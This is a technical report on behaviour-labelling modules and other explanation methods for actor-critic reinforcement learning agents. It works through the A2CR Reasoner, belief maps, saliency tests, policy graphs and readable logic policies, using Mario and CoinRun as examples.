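# Modules that label an agent's behaviour in actor-critic reinforcement learning

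## What a behaviour-labelling module is

A behaviour-labelling module is a component added to a reinforcement learning agent so that people can follow what the agent is doing. It uses data about each step the agent takes to sort that step into one of a few plainly named categories, such as "safe gain" or "exploration". Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Labelling modules attach to actor-critic agents, a large family in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates future reward, but neither outputs anything a person would recognise as a reason.

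*Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the fullest published example. Its system, A2CR, adds a third network, the Reasoner, to a standard actor-critic agent. The Reasoner labels each step as "breakout" (large gain, large change on the screen), "self-improvement" (gain with little change), "hovering" (little of either) or "prospect" (large change without immediate gain). It learns from labels that a rule computes from rewards, value estimates and changes in the picture, so no one has to label steps by hand. Guo and colleagues want to make reinforcement learning models easier to understand, trust and deploy. They tested A2CR on eight maps of the video game Super Mario Bros., but their experiments address that goal only indirectly, by comparing images, counting labels and examining a failed game. They report no study with users.

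### Actor, critic and temporal-difference error

The Mario agent, used here as a running example, receives a state at each time step, which is a stack of three game frames shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It then picks one of 12 actions, each a combination of controller buttons, such as those for running right or for running right and jumping. The game returns the next state and a reward, which is a single number. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the usual formal description of this process, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

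The agent learns to collect as much discounted reward as it can over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, which is less than 1. Guo and colleagues used γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value and a reward thirty steps away for about 4%. The agent's value estimates therefore mostly reflect near-term rewards, as does any label that a rule computes from them.

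The policy, or actor, gives each of the 12 actions a probability in the current state, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. The critic, or value function, written v(s), estimates the expected discounted future reward from state s if the agent keeps following its current policy. In A2CR, the actor and critic share three image-processing layers and then split into separate heads, which are final blocks of layers with their own outputs. One head outputs the 12 probabilities and the other outputs the value.

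Actor and critic both learn from the same quantity, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and r is the reward. The term v(s) is the critic's estimate before the step, and r + γv(s′) is a revised estimate that includes one step of real experience. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic's estimate for the current state is 10. If Mario jumps on an enemy, earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state with an estimate of 11, then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 11 − 10 = 0.9, so the step went slightly better than the critic estimated. If he instead runs towards a pit, earns nothing and reaches a state with an estimate of 4, then δ = 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4. When the game ends, the value of the next state counts as zero.

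Training turns δ into two adjustments. With w for the critic's parameters, θ for the actor's, and α and β for the step sizes, they are:

w ← w + α δ ∇v(s)

θ ← θ + β δ ∇log π(a|s)

The first update moves the critic's estimate for s towards the revised one. The second raises the probability of the action just taken if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives both rules (with an additional discount on the actor's) and explains that δ can serve both purposes because it is a single-sample estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. This is why the algorithm that A2CR extends is called advantage actor-critic, or A2C. The running text of the A2CR paper prints both updates with the sign reversed, but the losses in its pseudocode are correct.

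Developers commonly also add an entropy bonus, a term that favours policies that spread probability over several actions. Without it, the agent can settle too early on a mediocre policy.

### What probabilities and values leave out

If the policy assigns 80% probability to "run right and jump", that number doesn't show why. Mario may be clearing a pit or going for a coin, or the network may have learned that jumping right tends to earn reward regardless of what is on the screen. The critic's output doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it predicts total reward without breaking it down by source.

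*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that behaviour is easiest to interpret when explanations refer to end-goals, desires or rewards that people can understand, but warns that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous. Even when the reward function is known, someone still has to separate intended outcomes from side effects, as *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out. Anyone who calls an outcome intended must also call the necessary steps towards it intended. If Mario flattens an enemy on the way to the flag, the reward function alone does not show whether that was a means of reaching the flag or a side effect.

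The clearest evidence of how far this can go wrong comes from CoinRun, another platform game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an actor-critic agent that starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result, and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins wherever they appeared.

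Langosco and colleagues then examined the actor and critic separately. They averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an actor that followed those values should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to assign high values near the wall, although the reward was for the coin.

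Those three descriptions all fit the agent's behaviour on the training levels, and an observer could not have chosen between them from the action probabilities and value estimates there. The split between actor and critic is a particular problem for a labelling module because a label that depends on the critic's estimates can describe something the policy does not pursue.

The same researchers also made saliency maps, images that show which parts of the input most affected a network's output. One way to make such a map is to compute how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, and brighten the pixels with the largest response. In CoinRun, the end wall was at least as bright as the coin. This helped corroborate a hypothesis the researchers already had. A viewer with only the map would have to guess how the bright patches relate to the agent's behaviour.

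### The module, its inputs and its outputs

A labelling module is a network or output head, besides the policy and the critic, that assigns the agent's behaviour to human-readable categories. Its inputs could be any of the data from a step: the states before and after, the action, the reward, or the critic's estimates. It normally outputs one probability per category, and the most probable category becomes the label.

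In A2CR, the Reasoner's only input is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two consecutive states. It is trained on pseudo-labels, which a rule computes from the agent's own data, including rewards and value estimates. The trained network therefore has to predict, from the change in the image alone, a category that the rule defined partly by reward and value.

The module can label an action only after the agent has taken it, because the input includes the state that the action produced. Guo and colleagues call the label the "purpose" of the action. More strictly, it classifies a transition, which is what happened when the agent acted. Whether the label matches anything the policy was responding to beforehand has to be tested separately.

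The name "Reasoner" can also mislead, because the network is an image classifier with four outputs. It does not work through intermediate steps, weigh alternatives or write an argument, as a reader used to language models might expect, and it has no part in choosing the action. Modules in other designs produce more text, but they do not reason in this way or choose the action either. For example, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, train an additional head to predict a short templated description of the agent's state at every step.

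While the agent is still learning, a developer can track whether the mix of labels settles, which is some sign of whether the behaviour has settled. Once the agent is running, the module can label each step as soon as it ends. An operator might watch these labels for rapid switching between categories, which Guo and colleagues observed before a failure. Guo and colleagues also draw a saliency map from the Reasoner for each category, showing which regions of the screen contributed to "breakout" and which to "hovering". In their printed examples, these maps look tidier than the older kinds. But the Reasoner has its own image-processing layers, so the bright regions are those that affected its label, and they may differ from the regions that affected Mario's jump.

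### Three routes to an explanation

Explainable reinforcement learning has no agreed way of classifying its methods. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, found that earlier surveys used quite different schemes, and proposed another based on what a method explains and how. The most useful division for placing a labelling module is in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026), which separates policies that are interpretable by design, algorithms extended with a component that generates explanations, and methods that extract insight from a policy after training.

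A policy that is itself readable can be a decision tree, a set of rules or, in a very small problem, a table of the estimated value of every action in every state. The policy is then its own explanation, which is a considerable advantage, but the need for readability restricts the form the policy can take. In Mario, for example, the states are images, and there are far too many possible images to list in a table.

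Some methods, such as A2CR, leave the actor as an opaque network and add a module beside it that produces explanations while the agent learns. According to Deproost and colleagues, the benefit is that a user who notices the agent maximising its reward in an unacceptable way can intervene by rewriting the reward function or adding safety measures before the next round of training.

Post-hoc methods explain an agent after it has been trained, without changing the training. One example is a saliency map of the policy. Another is distillation, in which a developer fits a simpler model to imitate the original. Deproost and colleagues do this by dividing the state space into regions and fitting a linear function in each. Developers can apply post-hoc methods to agents that somebody else trained, but a distilled model may behave differently from the original or grow too large to read.

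Many papers, including *TREX* (2026), sort explanation methods into only two classes, intrinsic and post-hoc. A labelling module fits neither well, because the policy is not readable but the explaining part learns alongside it. The boundary with post-hoc methods is also unclear, since the Reasoner does not alter the training of the actor or the critic, and Guo and colleagues allow its training to start late, when the agent is already competent. A developer could probably train much the same classifier on a finished agent if the critic were still available.

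*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that no general post-hoc method can recover the outcome an agent was trying to achieve in traditional reinforcement learning, and that developers must gather the necessary information during training. This supports the second route if the aim is to explain intended outcomes. It gives less support to A2CR, because A2CR's labels record gain and visual change over a single step and contain no prediction of where the agent was heading.

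### Four questions about a label

"Does the module work?" is at least four separate questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

A label is accurate if it is the right one for the step. With pseudo-labels, accuracy depends on both how well the network reproduces the labelling rule and whether the rule's labels are right. The network may reproduce the rule perfectly while the rule assigns "hovering" to a step that any experienced player would call careful preparation for a jump.

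Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determines the agent's actions. CoinRun shows that a label can be accurate without being faithful. If a module labelled the agent's run on the training levels as "going for the coin", every human judge would probably agree, but the label would still be wrong about the policy, as became obvious once the coin was moved.

Finding out whether the labels help people understand the agent requires testing them with people. A reasonable test is whether someone who has seen the labels can better predict what the agent will do next or where it will fail. If people only find the labels clear, or like them, that is much weaker evidence.

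The last question is whether the labels improve trust calibration, the match between how much people rely on a system and how often it is right. More trust is not always better. Guo and colleagues' agents learned to finish the level in six of the eight Mario worlds but failed in worlds 2 and 8, so labels that made a viewer equally confident in all eight would have left that viewer worse off in those two.

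## Deciding between a labelling module and an explanation made after training

A developer who wants to explain an agent should decide before training whether to add anything to it, because only the final parameters remain after training unless someone stored the steps that produced them. An explanation that needs those steps must therefore be planned before training, while one that needs only the finished agent can be planned later.

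### The argument for starting during training

The best argument for building a labelling module early comes from Yau and colleagues, who proved that no general post-hoc method can recover intended outcomes. Their proof relies on a very small example that uses Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the discounted future reward expected from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-valued actions afterwards.

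The agent starts in state s₀. Action a₀ leads to an upper state, s₁, and action a₁ leads to a lower state, s₂, with no reward for either move. In s₁, a₀ earns 2 and a₁ earns 1. In s₂, the two rewards are swapped. The episode then ends, and rewards are not discounted.

A well-trained agent earns 2 on either branch, so Q(s₀, a₀), Q(s₀, a₁) and the value of s₀ are all 2. That value alone doesn't show which branch the agent would take. More generally, a value of 2 could mean a certain reward of 2 or an even chance of 4 or 0.

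The theorem covers problems with more than one optimal policy, and its entire proof is the counterexample. This rules out a method that is right in every case, but it doesn't show how often the ambiguity matters in practice. Yau and colleagues found a natural instance in Taxi, a standard test problem in which a car has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. At one point, the agent's best and second-best actions led to different but equally good plans.

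### Belief maps

Their remedy is to keep a second table, which they call a belief map, H, beside the Q-values during training. For each state and action, H(s, a) records the expected number of future visits to every state-action pair, with later visits discounted.

Yau and colleagues mainly use Q-learning, which updates a Q-value after each step like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

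The belief map has an update of the same form:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the state-action pair the agent has just visited and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The second rule adds this table in place of the reward in the first rule.

Suppose α is 0.5 and both tables start at zero. The first time the agent takes a₀ in s₁, it receives a reward of 2, so Q(s₁, a₀) rises to 1. At the same time, the entry for (s₁, a₀) in H(s₁, a₀) rises to 0.5. Multiplying that entry by the reward of 2 gives 1, which equals Q(s₁, a₀).

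Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds after every update when the agent stores its values in a table. Multiplying each entry of H(s, a) by its reward and summing the results gives Q(s, a). The proof is by induction and assumes that both tables start at zero and that the reward depends only on the state and action. Each update then changes both sides in the same way. Once the agent has learned the two-branch problem, the map for a₀ contains a visit to s₁ and the map for a₁ contains a visit to s₂, even though both maps give a Q-value of 2.

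The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, because the first step of the proof fails when the starting parameters are random. Yau and colleagues trained a separate network to approximate H and got maps they could interpret, but they acknowledge that the method could attribute the wrong intention to a deep agent.

The size of a belief map is another obstacle. A full map for Taxi, which has only 500 states and six actions, has nine million entries. Such a table is infeasible for Mario, where the states are images. Yau and colleagues suggest tracking future visits to human-readable concepts instead of states, so a chess move could be explained as leading to a pinned knight. A labelling module could similarly predict how many "breakout" steps lie ahead, which would be much closer to an intended outcome than A2CR's label for the step just taken.

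### What a simulator can recover

The theorem is about value functions, but an actor-critic agent also has an explicit policy. In the two-branch problem, the policy is enough to tell where the agent is going. If it gives a₀ a probability of 95%, the agent will almost certainly go up. For longer sequences, a developer without access to training can run the trained policy in a simulator a few hundred times from the state in question and count how often the agent ends up in each place. These runs show what the agent will do, but not what it learned to expect, which can be different.

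Yau and colleagues illustrate the difference with two blackjack agents, one trained well and the other trained on a small, fixed set of stored experience. In the position they compared, the player's cards added up to 7 and the dealer showed a 5. For each agent, the researchers plotted the future states predicted by a simulation and those in the agent's belief map. The weaker agent's map gave too much weight to going bust after taking a card, which explains why it tends to stop early. A simulation deals cards at their true odds, so it would reproduce the early stopping without revealing the mistaken expectation behind it.

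Which of these is more useful depends on who is asking. A developer trying to repair the blackjack agent would want the belief map, because it points to a fault in the training data. An operator who wants to know whether Mario is about to fall into a pit would be better off with the simulation.

A developer could keep a belief map for an actor-critic agent too. Yau and colleagues say that their reasoning applies to state values and that their method works for agents that learn from their own current policy. But the map would describe what the critic had learned, and the actor may be doing something else, as in CoinRun.

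### Saliency maps and the stories built on them

The reasons to wait until after training are largely practical. Somebody else may have trained the agent, or retraining may cost too much. A post-hoc method can't make the policy worse, because the policy is already finished. The developer can also choose the questions after seeing what goes wrong, whereas categories chosen before training may not fit the failure that turns up.

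Saliency maps are a common post-hoc choice for agents that learn from images. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found that maps based on tiny changes to individual pixels were generally poor, and developed an alternative based on blurring. They take the current frame, blur a small patch of it, and run the network again. The saliency of that patch for the actor is

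S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where I is the original input, I′ is the input with the blurred patch, and u is the list of raw scores that the actor converts into action probabilities. For the critic they use the squared change in its value estimate. They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which means about 256 extra runs of the network for an 80 by 80 frame instead of 6,400. They then overlay the results on the game, with the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

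Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But in the saliency map, the agent's paddle was almost the only bright region as the ball approached, and the ball was dark. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because Pong is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

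That is a plausible explanation, and nobody would have reached it just by watching the agent. Greydanus and colleagues also report that their maps helped non-experts reason about agents. But the map alone can't confirm the explanation, and changing the opponent would be a much better test.

Researchers seldom run tests like that. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found that only three had further experimental support. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

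They then ran their own tests of three explanations, on agents trained with A2C, the algorithm that A2CR extends. They used versions of Atari games with an editable internal state, so they could move an object and let the game redraw the screen. Blurring or masking pixels instead produces images that the game would never generate, and the network's response to those may be meaningless.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A gap in the wall, or tunnel, is bright on the map, but its brightness depended heavily on its location. The brightness faded when the researchers moved the bricks left and grew when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. People often say that agents learn to aim for the tunnel, but if that explanation were right, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when it moved.

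The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the agent's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. So the score did affect the agent, as the maps suggested, but its brightness was almost no help in predicting how the agent's behaviour would change.

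The last explanation, that the Amidar agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, was based on enemies seeming to light up as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found hardly any relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness. Moving the enemies closer or further away also made almost no difference, so viewers had mostly imagined the pattern.

Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations in two games, and chose ones that had caught their attention, so their results can't establish how often explanations based on saliency maps are wrong. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by experiment. The same advice applies to the maps that Guo and colleagues draw for each of A2CR's categories.

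### Inferring intentions from a record of behaviour

The post-hoc method closest to a labelling module is probably the one in *Intention-aware policy graphs*. Unlike a saliency map, it assigns named intentions to an agent at each moment. It needs only a record of states and actions, not access to the network, the reward function or the training.

A person writes a set of simple descriptions of the game, such as what the agent is holding or whether the pot is cooking. A program converts every recorded state into these descriptions and builds a policy graph by counting how often each described state leads to each action and next state. The person then guesses what the agent might want and defines each desire as an action in a certain kind of situation, such as pressing "interact" while holding soup at the serving point. For any state, the program adds up the probabilities of all the paths that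 lead the agent to fulfil a given desire. If the total reaches a threshold set by the user, the agent counts as intending to fulfil that desire.

The researchers tried this on 1,500 recorded episodes of Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup together. Some of the agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. In one kitchen layout, with the threshold at 50%, the method attributed an intention to a PPO agent 77% of the time, and the agent had an estimated 91% chance of fulfilling it. In another layout, the method attributed an intention to agents that specialised in delivering soup only about 15% of the time, because they spent long periods apparently idle, so the guessed desires left most of their behaviour unexplained.

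The descriptions matter as much as the desires. As a check, the researchers built policies directly from the graphs and ran them in the game. For one agent, the policy built from the simplest descriptions seems to have lost all of the original's average score of about 108. Adding the other cook's position to the descriptions recovered it. Any explanation based on the simpler graph would have left out something important to the agent's success.

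The word "intention" is also a problem because in this method it means a likely outcome. An agent that pressed buttons at random fulfilled its attributed intentions at a high rate, though the method attributed them in only a few states. On the original CoinRun training levels, a policy graph would almost certainly attribute to the agent an intention to get the coin, so it can mislead in the same way as a labelling module.

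### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Policy graphs can't properly answer questions such as "Why didn't you turn left?", because if the agent rarely turned left in that situation, the record contains little about what would have happened. A simulator can supply the missing case. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide which cases to simulate.

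In AXIS, a user might ask why a car changed lanes. The language model receives a description of the scene and chooses from a short list of queries. It can remove a vehicle, add one, change what a vehicle does from a given moment onward, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the result as text. The language model then drafts an explanation and either asks for another simulation or stops, with a limit of ten rounds.

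In one scenario, a car changed lanes because another had cut in front of it and was slowing down to turn. Without the simulator, the language model GPT-4.1 gave the wrong reason, that the other car had moved ahead and created space. With the simulator, it correctly answered that the first car was avoiding being held up.

The overall evidence is weaker than this example suggests. Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios and used another language model, rather than people, to score the explanations. All five models scored higher for correctness with the simulator than without it, with GPT-4.1 rising from 3.00 to 3.23 out of 5. However, the researchers counted the best-scoring of the several explanations AXIS drafted, which gives it an advantage over a single attempt without the simulator. The scoring model's predictions of a vehicle's next action improved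 with two of the five language models and got worse with three.

AXIS also did badly when a driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was out of sight. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose better queries. More importantly for this report, search algorithms drove the cars, so the results provide little evidence about learned actor-critic policies.

To find out whether a Mario-playing agent jumped because of an enemy, a developer can delete the enemy and run the policy again from the same point. If the agent still jumps, the enemy wasn't necessary for the jump. This test gives better evidence about the cause of an action than any label or saliency map. It doesn't require a language model, since a developer can choose the changes by hand, as Atrey and colleagues did. But it requires a simulator that allows such edits, which many real-world applications lack.

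### Making the policy itself readable

A developer who hasn't trained the agent yet can also consider a policy that people can read directly. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, build an actor from units that behave like the logical operations AND and OR. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, which is a set of AND conditions joined by ORs. Each input lies between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and before the final choice of action each unit computes

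y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ (max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

The tanh function squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. When δ is 1, the unit acts as an AND. For two inputs with a weight of 6 each, β is then −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6 and the output is almost 1. If one is false, the sum is 0 − 6 = −6 and the output is almost −1. When δ is −1, β is 6, so one true input is enough and the unit acts as an OR.

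The actor trains with PPO and an ordinary critic. Baugh and colleagues raise the strength of δ gradually from 0.1, because the network may fail to learn any rules if the logic is strict from the start. After training, they remove connections that make little difference, round the remaining weights in the AND layer to 6 or −6, and convert the network into logical rules. If the policy is close to deterministic, they can round the OR layer as well, and a user can then edit the rules and load them back into the network. With a labelling module, by contrast, changing a label has no effect on what the agent does.

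Baugh and colleagues report performance on a par with opaque networks across their tasks, but the rules may still be hard to use. For a policy that chooses between actions at random, the number of rules can double with every AND unit, so ten units could produce up to 1,024. If the input is an image, the network must first learn its own true-or-false features, which someone then has to interpret. In Mario, for example, a rule might be logically clear but refer only to "feature 3" and "feature 7". The same design can imitate an already trained network, and when used this way, it is a post-hoc method.

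### Choosing a route

A2CR also falls between the two options, because its Reasoner can begin after four-fifths of training. A developer who keeps the critic, the rewards and the game frames can build most of it after training. A belief map could in principle also be recovered later from a complete, ordered log of the training steps, because the theorem rules out only recovery from the values. That log would be huge for an agent that learns from images. Saving the critic and occasional copies of the agent during training takes few resources and is worth doing whichever option the developer chooses.

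If the agent already exists, the sensible first step is to run it in a simulator and change one thing at a time. If training has not begun and the inputs are meaningful facts rather than pixels, a readable policy is worth trying first. A labelling module makes most sense when someone needs continuous labels from a fixed set of categories, during training or operation, and simulating alternatives at every step would be too slow. Someone who wants to know what the agent learned to expect needs a component closer to a belief map than to A2CR.

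| Route | Access needed | Cost | Effect on the policy | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable policy, such as neural DNF-MT | Control over design and training, or a trained network to imitate | A restricted design, extra training losses and rule extraction | Dictates its form; users can edit some rules | Close approximations of the rules that select actions | The meaning of features the network invented; the outcomes the agent learned to expect |
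| Component added during training, such as A2CR or a belief map | The training process; for A2CR, a saved critic, rewards and frames may be enough | An extra network or table, plus a choice of categories for A2CR | None in A2CR or belief maps; possible if a module shares layers with the policy | A2CR: the category of each step. Belief map: the future states the agent learned to expect | The cause of an action, without a separate experiment; for A2CR, anything outside its categories |
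| Post-hoc explanation | Saliency: the network. Policy graph: recorded states and actions. Simulator queries: a runnable policy and an editable simulator | Saliency: hundreds of network runs per frame. Policy graph: many episodes and hand-written descriptions. Simulator queries: repeated simulations | None | Saliency: influential parts of the image. Policy graph: likely outcomes. Simulator queries: the effect of a changed situation | The outcomes the agent learned to expect; for saliency and policy graphs, which of several goals that fit the same behaviour is the real one |

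## Choosing the categories and a source of labels

The developer of a labelling module has to choose what the labels will describe and where the training examples will come from. These choices depend on each other, because a program can read some kinds of label from a game's memory, while others need a person's judgement.

### What a label can describe

Suppose Mario is running towards a pit with a coin above it. The agent presses the buttons to run right and jump, and in the next state Mario is in the air and touching the coin. That step could have at least five labels.

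| Kind of label | Label for this step | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Collected a coin" | Compare the game's state before and after the step |
| Skill | "Running jump" | Compare the surrounding steps with a definition of the skill |
| Subgoal | "Crossing the pit" | Divide the level into stages and see whether Mario lands on the far side |
| Estimated progress | "Going better than expected" | Compare the critic's estimates with the rewards that follow, over many games |
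| Purpose | "Jumping to get the coin" | Change the scene and see whether the agent still jumps |

A progress label should identify the source of its estimate. The progress label in the table comes from the agent's critic, but robotics researchers often use an outside observer. For example, the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes two systems, ROVER and ProcVLM, in which a model identifies completed subtasks from images and uses them to estimate progress. The critic's estimate can differ from an outside observer's, as it would in CoinRun once the coin has moved.

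Saying that an action had a purpose is the strongest of the five claims, because it concerns situations that never occurred. If Mario jumped to get the coin, the agent would have done something else without the coin, and the recorded step can't confirm that. Deleting the coin and running the policy again may not settle it either, because an agent that still jumps may be jumping because of the pit. If it also jumps when the coin is back and the pit is filled in, either one may be enough to make it jump, or it may jump regardless. The developer would need to remove both the coin and the pit to find out.

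Few developers will run that experiment for every kind of step, so it is usually better to label effects or skills and investigate purposes separately. A2CR's four categories, which Guo and colleagues call purposes, are closer to effects.

### Testing a set of categories

A set of categories should cover everything the agent does, including idle periods such as those in Overcooked. An "other" category helps, but if much of the behaviour falls into it, the set is missing a category.

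The categories should also be mutually exclusive if the module outputs a single label. "Jumping" and "collecting a coin" overlap because Mario can do both at once. Written rules for borderline cases help a lot. In *From Foundation to Application* (2026), a model divides robot videos into subtasks and chooses each subtask's action from a closed list of 18. Grasping, carrying and releasing an object count as one subtask. A new one begins only when the object or type of action changes, or when a sustained pause marks a new subgoal.

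There is no obvious right number of categories. A2CR has four, and a person reading labels live would probably struggle with 18. Rare categories also give the module few examples to learn from. The developer can test a list of categories by training an operator on it for ten minutes, taking it away, and asking the operator to label some new clips. If the operator keeps forgetting a category or mixing up two of them, the developer should merge some.

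A category's name should match what its rule detects. If a rule checks only whether Mario's height has increased, "going up" is a fair name, but "escaping an enemy" is a guess about why he moved.

Finally, the distinctions should matter to a decision. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise version of this test for concept bottlenecks, which are policies that compute each action only from predicted human-readable concepts, such as "the door is open". A concept is relevant if the agent would confuse states that need different actions without it. They measure the difference between two states as

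D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The error of a set of concepts, ε, is the largest D between any two states with identical concepts. A policy that uses those concepts achieves at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² less value than the best possible policy. With γ = 0.9 that is 200ε, so the guarantee is loose, but the measure is useful for choosing concepts. Raman and colleagues' selection method beat three simpler ones in four of five environments when they selected a quarter of the available concepts and assumed these were predicted perfectly. The margin over the best of the three ranged from 5% in the game Boxing to 159% in CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

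With A2CR, the decisions that matter are made by the person reading the labels, so two categories are worth separating only if some reader would respond to them differently. An operator who would leave Mario alone during both "self-improvement" and "prospect" needs only one category for the two, but a developer watching the agent train may need both.

### Asking people

People can supply any of the five kinds of label, but they are slow. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The players then matched their transcribed remarks to their actions, which produced 225 pairs.

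The researchers wanted a known right answer for every step, so they used these pairs to write a grammar. Its rules use the state before an action, the action and the state afterwards to choose suitable sentences. They then trained an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation, to turn the same information into a sentence. On three maps, the network's sentences matched the correct rule 69% to 80% of the time, while always choosing the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%. These figures measure how well the network reproduced the grammar, not whether a sentence was true of the agent. The grammar is close to what a labelling module needs, since a developer could drop the sentences and train a classifier to predict which rule applies.

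Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, later trained a network directly on people's words. Their version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after each action while the player explained it into a microphone. Players could correct the automatic transcript, reuse an explanation for a repeated move, and review everything at the end alongside a replay. Sixty players spent about 36 minutes each and produced more than 2,000 explanations in total, or roughly a minute per explanation.

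The researchers trained two versions of the network. One received only the 7 by 7 block of squares around the frog, and its explanations were short and local. The other received the whole board, and its explanations were longer and included more planning. The researchers replaced a fifth of the whole board's squares with dummy values to discourage the second version from learning coincidences. The style of an explanation therefore depended partly on the network's input, even for the same move.

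The main problem is that the players were explaining their own moves, so the network explains an agent's move by producing what a person might have said after making it. If the agent hops left because of a quirk of its training, the network can still produce a sensible human reason. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this and define a rationale as an explanation that need not reveal how the agent really decided.

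For a labelling module, it would be safer to show people clips of the agent and ask them to pick an effect or skill from a fixed list. This is also quicker than collecting explanations. If two people label the same clips, their disagreements show which categories are unclear.

### Finding clusters and naming them afterwards

A developer can let a program group similar states instead of choosing the categories in advance. The developer can then work out what each group means. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, built a module that groups states while a PPO agent trains.

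The agent's image-processing layers turn each state into a long list of numbers, and a small extra network turns that list into a point on a flat map. States that were close together in the original numbers should stay close on the map. To encourage this, the researchers compute the similarity of every pair of states i and j as a share of the total, once from the original numbers (pᵢⱼ) and once from the map (qᵢⱼ). The training loss is

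L = −Σ pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ

For given values of p, the loss is smallest when q equals p. The module also places eight markers on the map and assigns each state to the nearest one. Training moves each marker towards the states assigned to it. The marker's number identifies the state's cluster and is fed into the policy, so this module can affect the agent's behaviour in a way the Reasoner can't. The agents' scores stayed close to those of ordinary PPO agents.

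The researchers then looked at clips and averaged images from each cluster and wrote descriptions. In Ninja, a platform game in which the agent must reach a mushroom at the far right, one cluster contained small jumps in the middle of the level and another contained walking along a ledge before jumping to a higher one. Fifteen evaluators mostly agreed that the clips matched the descriptions. But one cluster covered two behaviours, walking from the start of the level to the first platform and crossing that platform when there was no higher ledge to jump to. Two other clusters both contained high jumps and differed in whether the ledge below was still visible, a distinction few operators would need.

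The most revealing cluster was described as moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom. Zhang and colleagues found that the wall on the right put the agent in this cluster, whether or not a mushroom was there. In one episode with no mushroom in view, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time and stayed in the cluster. "Near the right-hand wall" would therefore be a better name than "touching the mushroom". This is a good argument for clustering, because nobody would have put that category on a list of skills. It also shows how easily people choose a name that fits the usual case but misdescribes the agent's behaviour.

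Clustering needs no labelled examples, but somebody has to interpret the clusters, and probably has to do so again whenever the agent is retrained. The researchers set the number of clusters to eight by hand. They warn that the clusters become chaotic when the policy is far from optimal, so the method is a poor choice for labelling behaviour early in training.

### Asking a vision-language model

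Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can label frames in place of a person. The best measurements of their accuracy concern facts about the state, such as an object's position, which is easier to define than a behaviour.

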